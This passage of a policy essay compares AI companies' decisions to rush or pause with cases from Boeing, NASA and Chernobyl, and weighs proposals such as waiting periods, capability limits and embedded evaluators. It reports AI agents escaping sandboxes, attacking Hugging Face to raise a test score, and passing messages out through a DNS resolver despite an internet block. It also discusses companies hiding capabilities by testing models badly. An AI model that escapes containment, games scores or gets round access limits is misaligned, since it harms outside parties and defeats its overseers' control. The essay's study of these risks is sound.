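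| Starliner launch, 2024 | SpaceX, for Boeing | A long series of launch dates | NASA and Boeing | Partly: NASA knew of the thruster risk and accepted it | Temporary loss of control, then docking |
| Starliner return, 2024 | SpaceX, for Boeing | Freeing a docking port | NASA | Yes | Crew safe in another spacecraft |
| Artemis II, 2024–26 | China | Planned launch date | NASA | Partly: NASA delayed and changed the path but kept the shield | Crew safe |

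## What have AI companies done when waiting could cost them their lead?

AI companies have both hurried and waited in the past few years, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did both within eight months. Reports of rushed safety tests come mostly from employees who spoke to newspapers anonymously, while the companies themselves announced nearly all the pauses. It is hard to tell which behaviour is more typical, because companies have good reason to publicise their caution and keep quiet about their haste, while newspapers prefer to report the haste.

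### Hurried releases before 2026

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. It released a later model, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into one week to meet that date, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the safety testing team told the Post that a week had been enough to finish the tests but was not the best way to work. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

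The date looks like an internal deadline, since OpenAI had picked it and could have moved it. Google opened its annual developers' conference the next day, so competition with Google may have influenced the choice, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models, and its sources blamed competition. The Decoder also cited reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of the tests. That is a fair point, because computers can repeat tests much faster than people can. But one of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months, and automated tests mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of.

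The clearest case of pressure from a rival came in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3, released in November, beat OpenAI's models on many tests. On 1 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants so that employees could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, ten days later. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it. OpenAI said it had been developing the model for months and that the code red did not explain the timing.

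Investors added to the pressure. OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, which it could hardly do unless ChatGPT kept growing. But Altman put off advertising, which would have brought in money, so he was probably more worried about losing users to Google than about the next financial results. Employees reportedly wanted time to make GPT-5.2 better, which doesn't necessarily mean safer. The code red shows that a rival could change OpenAI's priorities within two weeks, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI skipped any safety work.

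### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 followed an accident. The company tests unreleased models in sandboxes, computer environments meant to have no internet access. In July, thousands of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of one. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut the agents down.

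OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Kahn dates the pause to late July. OpenAI gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller runs and work on customer products continued.

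By then OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it had announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of its hacking abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the critical rating in *Path to Astra* and said the model would need stronger safeguards.

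The second pause began on 20 September, after another escape. An agent working on a search task had no permission to use the internet, but it had access to a DNS resolver, the service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. It used the resolver to pass messages to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

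The escape shows that OpenAI had restarted in August with a hole in its defences. It may have restarted too early, or perhaps nobody would have found the hole without running the models again, in which case a longer pause would not have helped. OpenAI's reports may also be incomplete. Transluce, an independent research organisation, found signs that one of OpenAI's agents had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this.

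Waiting before anything has gone badly wrong is harder for a company than stopping after an accident, because an accident creates its own pressure to stop. By August OpenAI faced angry victims, worried officials and the chance of a worse attack, which made carrying on risky too. Boeing also cut the production rate of the 737 MAX after a second aircraft crashed.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closer to passing that test. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It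 will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects, Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, it also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

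Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which is true in a narrow sense, but Anthropic did have a warning. In September, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. Anthropic was learning from a competitor's accident, as aircraft makers and airlines routinely do. The operators at Chernobyl, by contrast, never learned the real causes of the 1975 accident near Leningrad.

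Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given anything up. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would surely expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. Outsiders cannot settle this because they don't know what Anthropic would otherwise have done in November. Its internal schedules would help answer the question, and independent evaluators now working inside the company might be able to see them.

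### Did one company's pause slow the others?

When OpenAI described its first pause in August, Anthropic did not stop and said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right, if its own sandboxes were sound, but a company trying to get ahead while a competitor was paused would also say this.

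Three months later Anthropic did slow down, and it may have risked less by doing so because OpenAI, its closest competitor, had just been delayed. OpenAI had stopped important parts of its training for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in the autumn, and had held back its largest run for longer. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had lost roughly as much time as Anthropic was now giving up. Nobody at Anthropic has said that OpenAI's delays influenced the decision.

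Amodei believes that one company's caution can spread through recruitment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked new employees who had joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he wrote, almost always became more interested in the practice. This is his own account, without figures. It is plausible because talented researchers are scarce and can choose where to work, but it would spread practices that recruits admire rather than long delays that keep them from building anything.

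Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, thinks this strategy partly defeats itself. Amodei accepts that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's effort to lead therefore pushes its competitors to race as well as to be careful. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic causes some of the competitive pressure it faces.

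### Six weeks, or two to three days?

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is about 5% to 7% of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explained that the estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress and is probably slightly too low.

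The gap is so large because Anthropic is delaying one stage of work on one model while the rest of its research continues. Its staff can still invent better training methods, run experiments and improve existing models. When pretraining starts in January, it can use what they have learned by then, so Anthropic should lose less time than the full length of the delay.

The 14-day wait could have a greater effect, although it sounds smaller. Lifland estimated that if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait would recur with every major new model, and it would slow the process that makes each model arrive sooner than the last. Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment, so these estimates assume it continues, and they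 are medians from a wide range of possible results.

The two to three days also cast doubt on how much Anthropic sacrificed, because a delay that hardly slows its progress hardly reduces its lead. Amodei and Lifland could both be right if they were measuring different things, since Anthropic might start selling its next model six weeks late even though its research was only a few days behind. But if the delay was a great concession to safety, it must have set Anthropic back substantially in some respect.

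Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and security, not to postpone danger. Six weeks of good work on those could be worth far more than three days. Better security would also make the model harder for a competitor to steal, so some of that work might protect Anthropic's lead.

### What may a company change if its rivals are less careful?

Both companies have published safety policies that describe when they should hold a model back, and both policies make some allowance for competitors. OpenAI's policy is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but in September it was still referring to the April 2025 version, and at the end of that month it was still working on new rules for training.

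OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in hacking, biology and chemistry, or improving AI itself, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This fixed limit seems to have worked much like the crosswind limit that stopped NASA from launching Challenger on 27 January 1986. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the limit.

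The framework also has an exception. When OpenAI introduced this version, it wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this exception.

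The reasoning behind the exception is that if criminals can already use one company's unprotected model to build a weapon, a second model with weak protection adds little danger. This holds fairly well for misuse, but not for a model that escapes from its own developer, because a competitor's escaped agents would not make OpenAI's any less harmful. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and carelessness by a rival would not have excused OpenAI for letting them out.

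Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. The reason given in the new version, Axios reported, is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, it "could result in a world that is less safe". Time reported that month that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company level with its competitors, or slightly behind, would therefore have no such duty. The November delay went further than the policy's argument would suggest, since Amodei described the leading companies as close together.

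### When does a careful company lose by waiting?

Anthropic's argument depends on how much safer it is than its competitors. A reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated this with a company that has an 80% chance of developing advanced AI safely, compared with 60% for its rivals. If the company has a 50% chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good result is 70%.

Now suppose that a delay reduces the company's chance of being first to 40%. If it gains nothing else from the time, the overall chance of a good result falls to 68%. To break even, the company would have to use the delay to raise its own chance of success from 80% to 85%, which is demanding but not unreasonable. Raising it to 90% would make everyone safer than if the company had not delayed, even though a less careful rival would be more likely to win.

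If the company's rivals were as careful as it was, letting them overtake it would not make the world more dangerous, so any improvement in its own safety would be worth the delay. The case for carrying on therefore depends entirely on the difference between 80% and 60%. The company has to estimate that difference itself, and most companies would like to think that they are the careful ones. If two competitors both believe this, each will conclude that staying ahead of the other is safest.

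Boeing could not have used this argument, because nobody would have been safer if American Airlines bought its jets from Boeing instead of Airbus. When NASA or Boeing hurried, their leaders at least knew they were doing it for customers, money or prestige. An AI company can hurry for the same reasons and sincerely call it a safety measure, which makes its motives harder to judge, perhaps even for its own staff.

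### What did waiting cost?

No AI company has published how much it lost by pausing. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. In November it said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). OpenAI did not name a customer it had lost, whereas Boeing could have named American Airlines.

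Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for the delay. The company had gone public only 11 days before Amodei's announcement, after raising a record $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the Monday he made it. The rise counts against the idea that investors would never accept a delay, but a single day's trading proves very little, and shareholders may have doubted that this delay would cost much.

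AI customers can usually change supplier much faster than an airline can. A company with an inferior model may lose users within weeks, but it can win them back with its next release, whereas it takes Boeing years to win back an airline that orders 260 jets from Airbus. This suggests that waiting would hurt Anthropic's business less than it would have hurt Boeing's.

The opposite view is that a small lead will grow, because AI now helps build its successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, largely with the help of AI. If that continues, a company that falls six weeks behind might never catch up. But the leaders might instead lose their advantage because competitors copy their methods, which has often happened so far. Companies that expect leads to grow will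 find waiting harder, even if they are wrong.

If every company waited, none would lose its lead, but they would still have to pay for their data centres, and people would wait longer for whatever good the models might do. Amodei takes that delay personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The companies have complained more, however, about the risk of losing their lead. Last summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to support an international way of slowing development. Axios reported that they named "intense competitive pressure" as the obstacle.

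### Can anyone inside a company stop the work?

The Thiokol engineers who opposed Challenger's launch felt that they had to prove the rocket would fail. OpenAI's monitoring rules reverse that burden of proof for one kind of danger. If its system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under such a rule, a worried employee doesn't have to win an argument to get the work paused, provided that people follow the rule even in the middle of the night during an important training run.

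Larger decisions remain with the people who run OpenAI. Under its Preparedness Framework, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. All of them are part of the company and know what its competitors are doing.

The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

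Government has so far had little say in whether AI companies delay their work. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily. No regulator ordered the delay or had to approve the restart.

### How do AI companies differ from Boeing, NASA and Chernobyl?

| | Boeing | NASA | Chernobyl | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Airbus | Arianespace, for some launches | None | Several, in the United States and China |
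| Would waiting have avoided the accident? | Yes | Yes, for that launch | Yes, if Unit 4 had stayed shut until its rods were safe | Only an accident with the company's own models |
| Who was at risk? | Passengers and crew | The crew | Workers and people across a wide region | Possibly everyone |

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies, whereas Boeing had one competitor. If two AI companies agreed to wait, the others would still be free to carry on. A company that fears only its least careful rival also has more companies that could be that rival.

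Airbus, also a foreign company, needed the FAA's approval before an American airline could fly its aircraft, but a Chinese company can train a model without the American government's approval. Amodei put the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months. If Chinese companies kept going, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, which leaves room for a short delay but not for many of them.

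AI can also harm people and companies that have no commercial tie to its developer. Passengers on the 737 MAX had at least bought tickets from Boeing's customers, the airlines, which could cancel their orders. Hugging Face had not bought the models that attacked it. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such an attack would also hurt any AI company that had waited.

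## What would let an AI company wait?

An AI company rushing to meet an internal deadline can move the date or let someone who is not responsible for the schedule halt work on safety grounds. A company rushing because of a rival needs a limit that binds all the competitors at once, by agreement or by law, or a reason to think it would lose little by waiting alone.

### NASA's independent technical authority

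Columbia's managers were working towards a date that NASA could have moved. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements, rule on every request to waive them and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under such a plan, Lawrence Mulloy would have needed someone else's approval to waive his own launch restriction before the Challenger accident.

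NASA gave the authority to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists to exercise it over particular systems. Michael Griffin, who became head of NASA in 2005, later ran it through the engineering departments at the agency's field centres. NASA also created separate authorities for safety and crew health.

The arrangement was tested in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight since the accident. Pieces of foam called ice-frost ramps could still break off the fuel tank. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned the ramps. Griffin overruled them, partly because a delay would leave less time for the remaining station flights before the shuttle retired in 2010. An internal deadline was therefore still a reason to fly. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on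 the station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery landed safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right.

The objections at least reached the person who made the decision, unlike those of Thiokol's engineers in 1986. In 2024 the technical authorities supported bringing Starliner back without its crew, but they had not prevented NASA from launching it with its thruster problem unsolved. They have been better at getting a warning heard than at stopping a launch. A body inside an organisation probably cannot do much more, since the head can always overrule it. When the deadline is internal, getting the warning heard may be enough, because the head can also move the date.

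An AI company could copy this cheaply by giving a safety team the right to refuse a release and paying nobody on the team a bonus for meeting the release date. Such a team might have gotten OpenAI more than a week to test GPT-4o. It would have had a harder time delaying a release in December 2025, when Sam Altman was worried about losing users to Google.

### The rules that Boeing and Airbus share

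Neither Boeing nor Airbus can sell a new airliner to an American airline until the FAA has certified the design, and Europe's regulator has the same power there. If the FAA demands another test of every new design, Boeing does not have to worry that Airbus will win orders by skipping it.

This protection failed on the MAX even though the rules applied to both companies, partly because the FAA left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. The rules also let Boeing certify the MAX as a new version of a 1960s aircraft, which exempted it from some later requirements. Airbus used the same procedure for the A320neo. Even when a common rule stops companies from competing through violations, they can still exploit its gaps to compete.

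In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems. It also gave them two years to certify any remaining airliners that lacked a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing could not certify the MAX 7 and MAX 10 in time. Its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, had warned that the company might cancel the MAX 10, which competes with the Airbus A321neo. In December 2022 Congress exempted both, but required Boeing to improve the angle-of-attack system and give pilots a way to silence false stall warnings.

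The compromise was defensible because those changes addressed problems that the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews had faced. But Congress had softened a rule for everyone after one company, Boeing, warned that the rule would harm it. AI companies can make the same appeal by citing competition from China instead of Airbus.

### The cap on 737 production

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Nobody died. Later that month the FAA barred Boeing from raising MAX production above 38 a month. In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines, and Boeing hoped to reach 47 during 2026.

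In 2018 Ed Pierson had failed to persuade managers to stop the same production line. The FAA could cap production without persuading them, and it made any increase depend on evidence about quality and set no date for one. But the cap restrained only Boeing. In 2024 Airbus delivered 766 airliners and Boeing 348. The cap explains little of that gap, because quality problems and a strike kept Boeing well below 38 MAXs a month for much of the year. Airbus was also poorly placed to take Boeing's impatient customers, since airlines had already booked most of its A320 production for years ahead.

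A regulator can therefore make one company wait without holding back its rival, and the one that waits may lose fairly little if the rival has no spare capacity. An AI company could not count on its rivals lacking capacity for long. A rival may run short of computing power for a while, but it does not need years to build a copy of its model for each customer.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

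No regulator has comparable power over AI companies, though Dario Amodei wants the United States to create one. In September 2026 he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on the pace of development, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. In November he set out five principles for a law.

Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The fourth principle is a speed limit on AI that helps to build its successors, and the fifth is a set of capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching improvements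 in safety and security.

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the period. This would give people time to study a model before it helped design the next. Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait of 14 days, which it may extend, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

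Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A company that skipped the wait while its rivals complied could gain roughly that much time on them. The leading American companies are so closely matched that two months could be enough to take the lead.

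The embedded evaluators would be the main check. A company would find it hard to hide its use of a new model from them, because much of the research staff would have to be involved. It could more easily exploit the words "significantly more capable" by improving its models in many small steps and arguing that none was large enough to trigger the wait. Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait would apply to every step, which he admits is generous.

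The checker for the capability thresholds would be an agency with the power to block a model's release, internal use or training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thought this came close to a licence to train and was the most far-reaching idea in the essay. A company that concealed what its model could do could keep training while its rivals stopped. It could do this without lying outright, simply by testing the model badly.

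The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei considered this in September but now prefers thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland accepts that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but expects endless disputes over which models are dangerous because the science of risk assessment is immature. Computing power is easier to measure, but companies could still cheat. The same chips can run experiments or serve customers, so a company could record one use as the other.

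Limits based on computing power can also go out of date. In December, Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, far fewer than outsiders had estimated (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). California's frontier AI law, signed in 2025, uses 10²⁶ calculations as the threshold for a frontier model. A company that kept improving its methods could fall below that threshold without trying to evade the law.

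Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Parekh notes that Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill. The bill would still need President Trump's signature.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

On the day Amodei published his principles, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of mutual limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how far superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. The companies would raise the limits as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The level of the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the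 models were doing.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's predictions of the next piece of text are as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower is better for both. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores a few days earlier, although they gave competitors a clearer idea of its position.

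Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a number for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking it. Their proposal is much closer to an invitation to negotiate than to a finished rule. They argued that shared rules would stop careful companies from being left behind, which is the right problem to address. But if nobody checks compliance, a company that quietly passed the limit would get a generation of models ahead of its rivals and might lose nothing.

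### Kaplan's objections

Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but thought that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures a model after pretraining, so it misses whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many tests:

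| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

An agreement among the companies not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

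Cheating would also be easy. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Kaplan thought this would cost it almost nothing, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). A limit would reverse companies' usual incentive to exaggerate their results.

Even honest companies might respond badly. If they could not improve pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

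There is a good case for keeping loss as one measure among several. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's scores barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but have improved sharply since. A limit on loss would have missed most of the progress in the earlier period, but it might restrain companies now. Companies would first need to test their models on the same text, because each currently uses its own data and units. One METR employee preferred a limit on loss to one on computing power, since much of the recent acceleration has come from using that power more efficiently.

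Kaplan would add a measure of the finished model's capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. A dishonest company could make a model do badly on these tests too, so the auditors would have to run them independently and try to draw out abilities the company had hidden.

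### How much can an embedded evaluator see?

Most of these checks depend on evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists some of what these evaluators would monitor, including how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

METR has already tried something similar. It freely shared its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to withhold anything that could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, but it means that competitors cannot check for themselves whether Anthropic is keeping a promise and have to trust METR.

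METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence and to say whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, which would make a whitewash difficult. A government agency could go further, because it could examine secret material without publishing it, as bank supervisors do. The evaluators in Amodei's plan could not halt a training run on their own, so they would have less authority than NASA's chief engineer unless an agency was ready to act on their reports.

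### Should the companies pause instead?

Amodei wants companies to slow down but calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible. A pause would gain time and show China that the Americans were serious about an international agreement to slow down. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

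The two sides differ mainly over how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an American slowdown alone can't be enough. Even a year or two would probably use up that lead, so Amodei's plan also depends on China slowing down or falling further behind. He hopes to achieve this partly through export controls on advanced chips.

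Lifland's plan has a similar weakness, because if China kept going while the United States paused to negotiate, the Americans would use up the lead he wants them to fall back on. An American pause might slow Chinese companies too, since they have often caught up by copying American methods, but nobody knows by how much.

Anthropic has said in the past that a meaningful pause would need several leading companies in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Scientific American reports that Anthropic's loose model was the control of intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Under a 1987 treaty on these missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years, much as evaluators might work inside AI companies. The treaty ended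 in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile.

A few hidden missiles would have made little difference to countries that had thousands of nuclear weapons. A hidden AI project could matter much more, particularly if AI speeds up its own development and a small lead grows. Missiles are also easier to count than experiments. An AI treaty would therefore need better inspection than the missile treaty had. A government would struggle to hide a large data centre completely, though, because large data centres use so much electricity.

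### Would limits protect the companies in front?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that keep competitors from catching up.

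Karpf's objection is a good reason to be suspicious of rules that the leading companies write, but not every limit would favour them. A capability threshold stops the most advanced company first, and the others can keep catching up until they reach the threshold too. Audits and licences are more likely to protect the leaders, because a small company would find it harder to afford the paperwork. Legislators could reduce that danger by applying the requirements only to frontier models. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's plan, in which the companies would choose the limits themselves, than to Amodei's, in which an agency could overrule Anthropic.

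Competition law is a practical obstacle to any private agreement to wait. In the United States, rivals who agree to restrict what they produce risk prosecution as a cartel, even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the court answered that an argument against competition itself should be made to Congress.

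AI companies that agreed to delay their models for safety could face the same answer. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support. Pachocki suggested that each company adopt the common limits individually, which might carry less legal risk than a joint agreement but would also make dropping out easier. A law avoids the legal risk, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with each other.

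### When does it make sense to wait alone?

Until such a law exists, a company can still delay without any promise from its competitors. This is easiest with a large lead. A company that is six months ahead can spend six weeks on safety and remain more than four months ahead, even if nobody else slows down. NASA had a lead of years over China when it delayed Artemis II. When companies are almost level, a six-week delay could decide which one leads.

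A company also loses less of its lead by waiting if its rivals are likely to follow. If it delays for six weeks and they then delay for three, its lead shrinks by only three weeks. AI companies do sometimes copy each other's safety measures. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that Altman promised to admit independent evaluators soon after Amodei did. Anthropic in turn published its loss figures days after Pachocki published OpenAI's. But these steps were much easier than stopping a training run, so they are only weak evidence that rivals would match a long delay.

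A company that doubts its rivals will wait could promise to wait only if they do. This would be less risky than pausing first, provided the company could tell whether its rivals had stopped.

Finally, waiting makes sense when the company itself would suffer most from an accident. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to repair its sandboxes in 2026, whatever Google and Anthropic were doing, because another escape could have brought lawsuits and government intervention. Amodei's proposal to preserve companies' liability would strengthen this motive by making them pay for more of the harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but doubts it is enough. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so if a $1 trillion disaster would bankrupt it, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to avoid a $10 trillion one.
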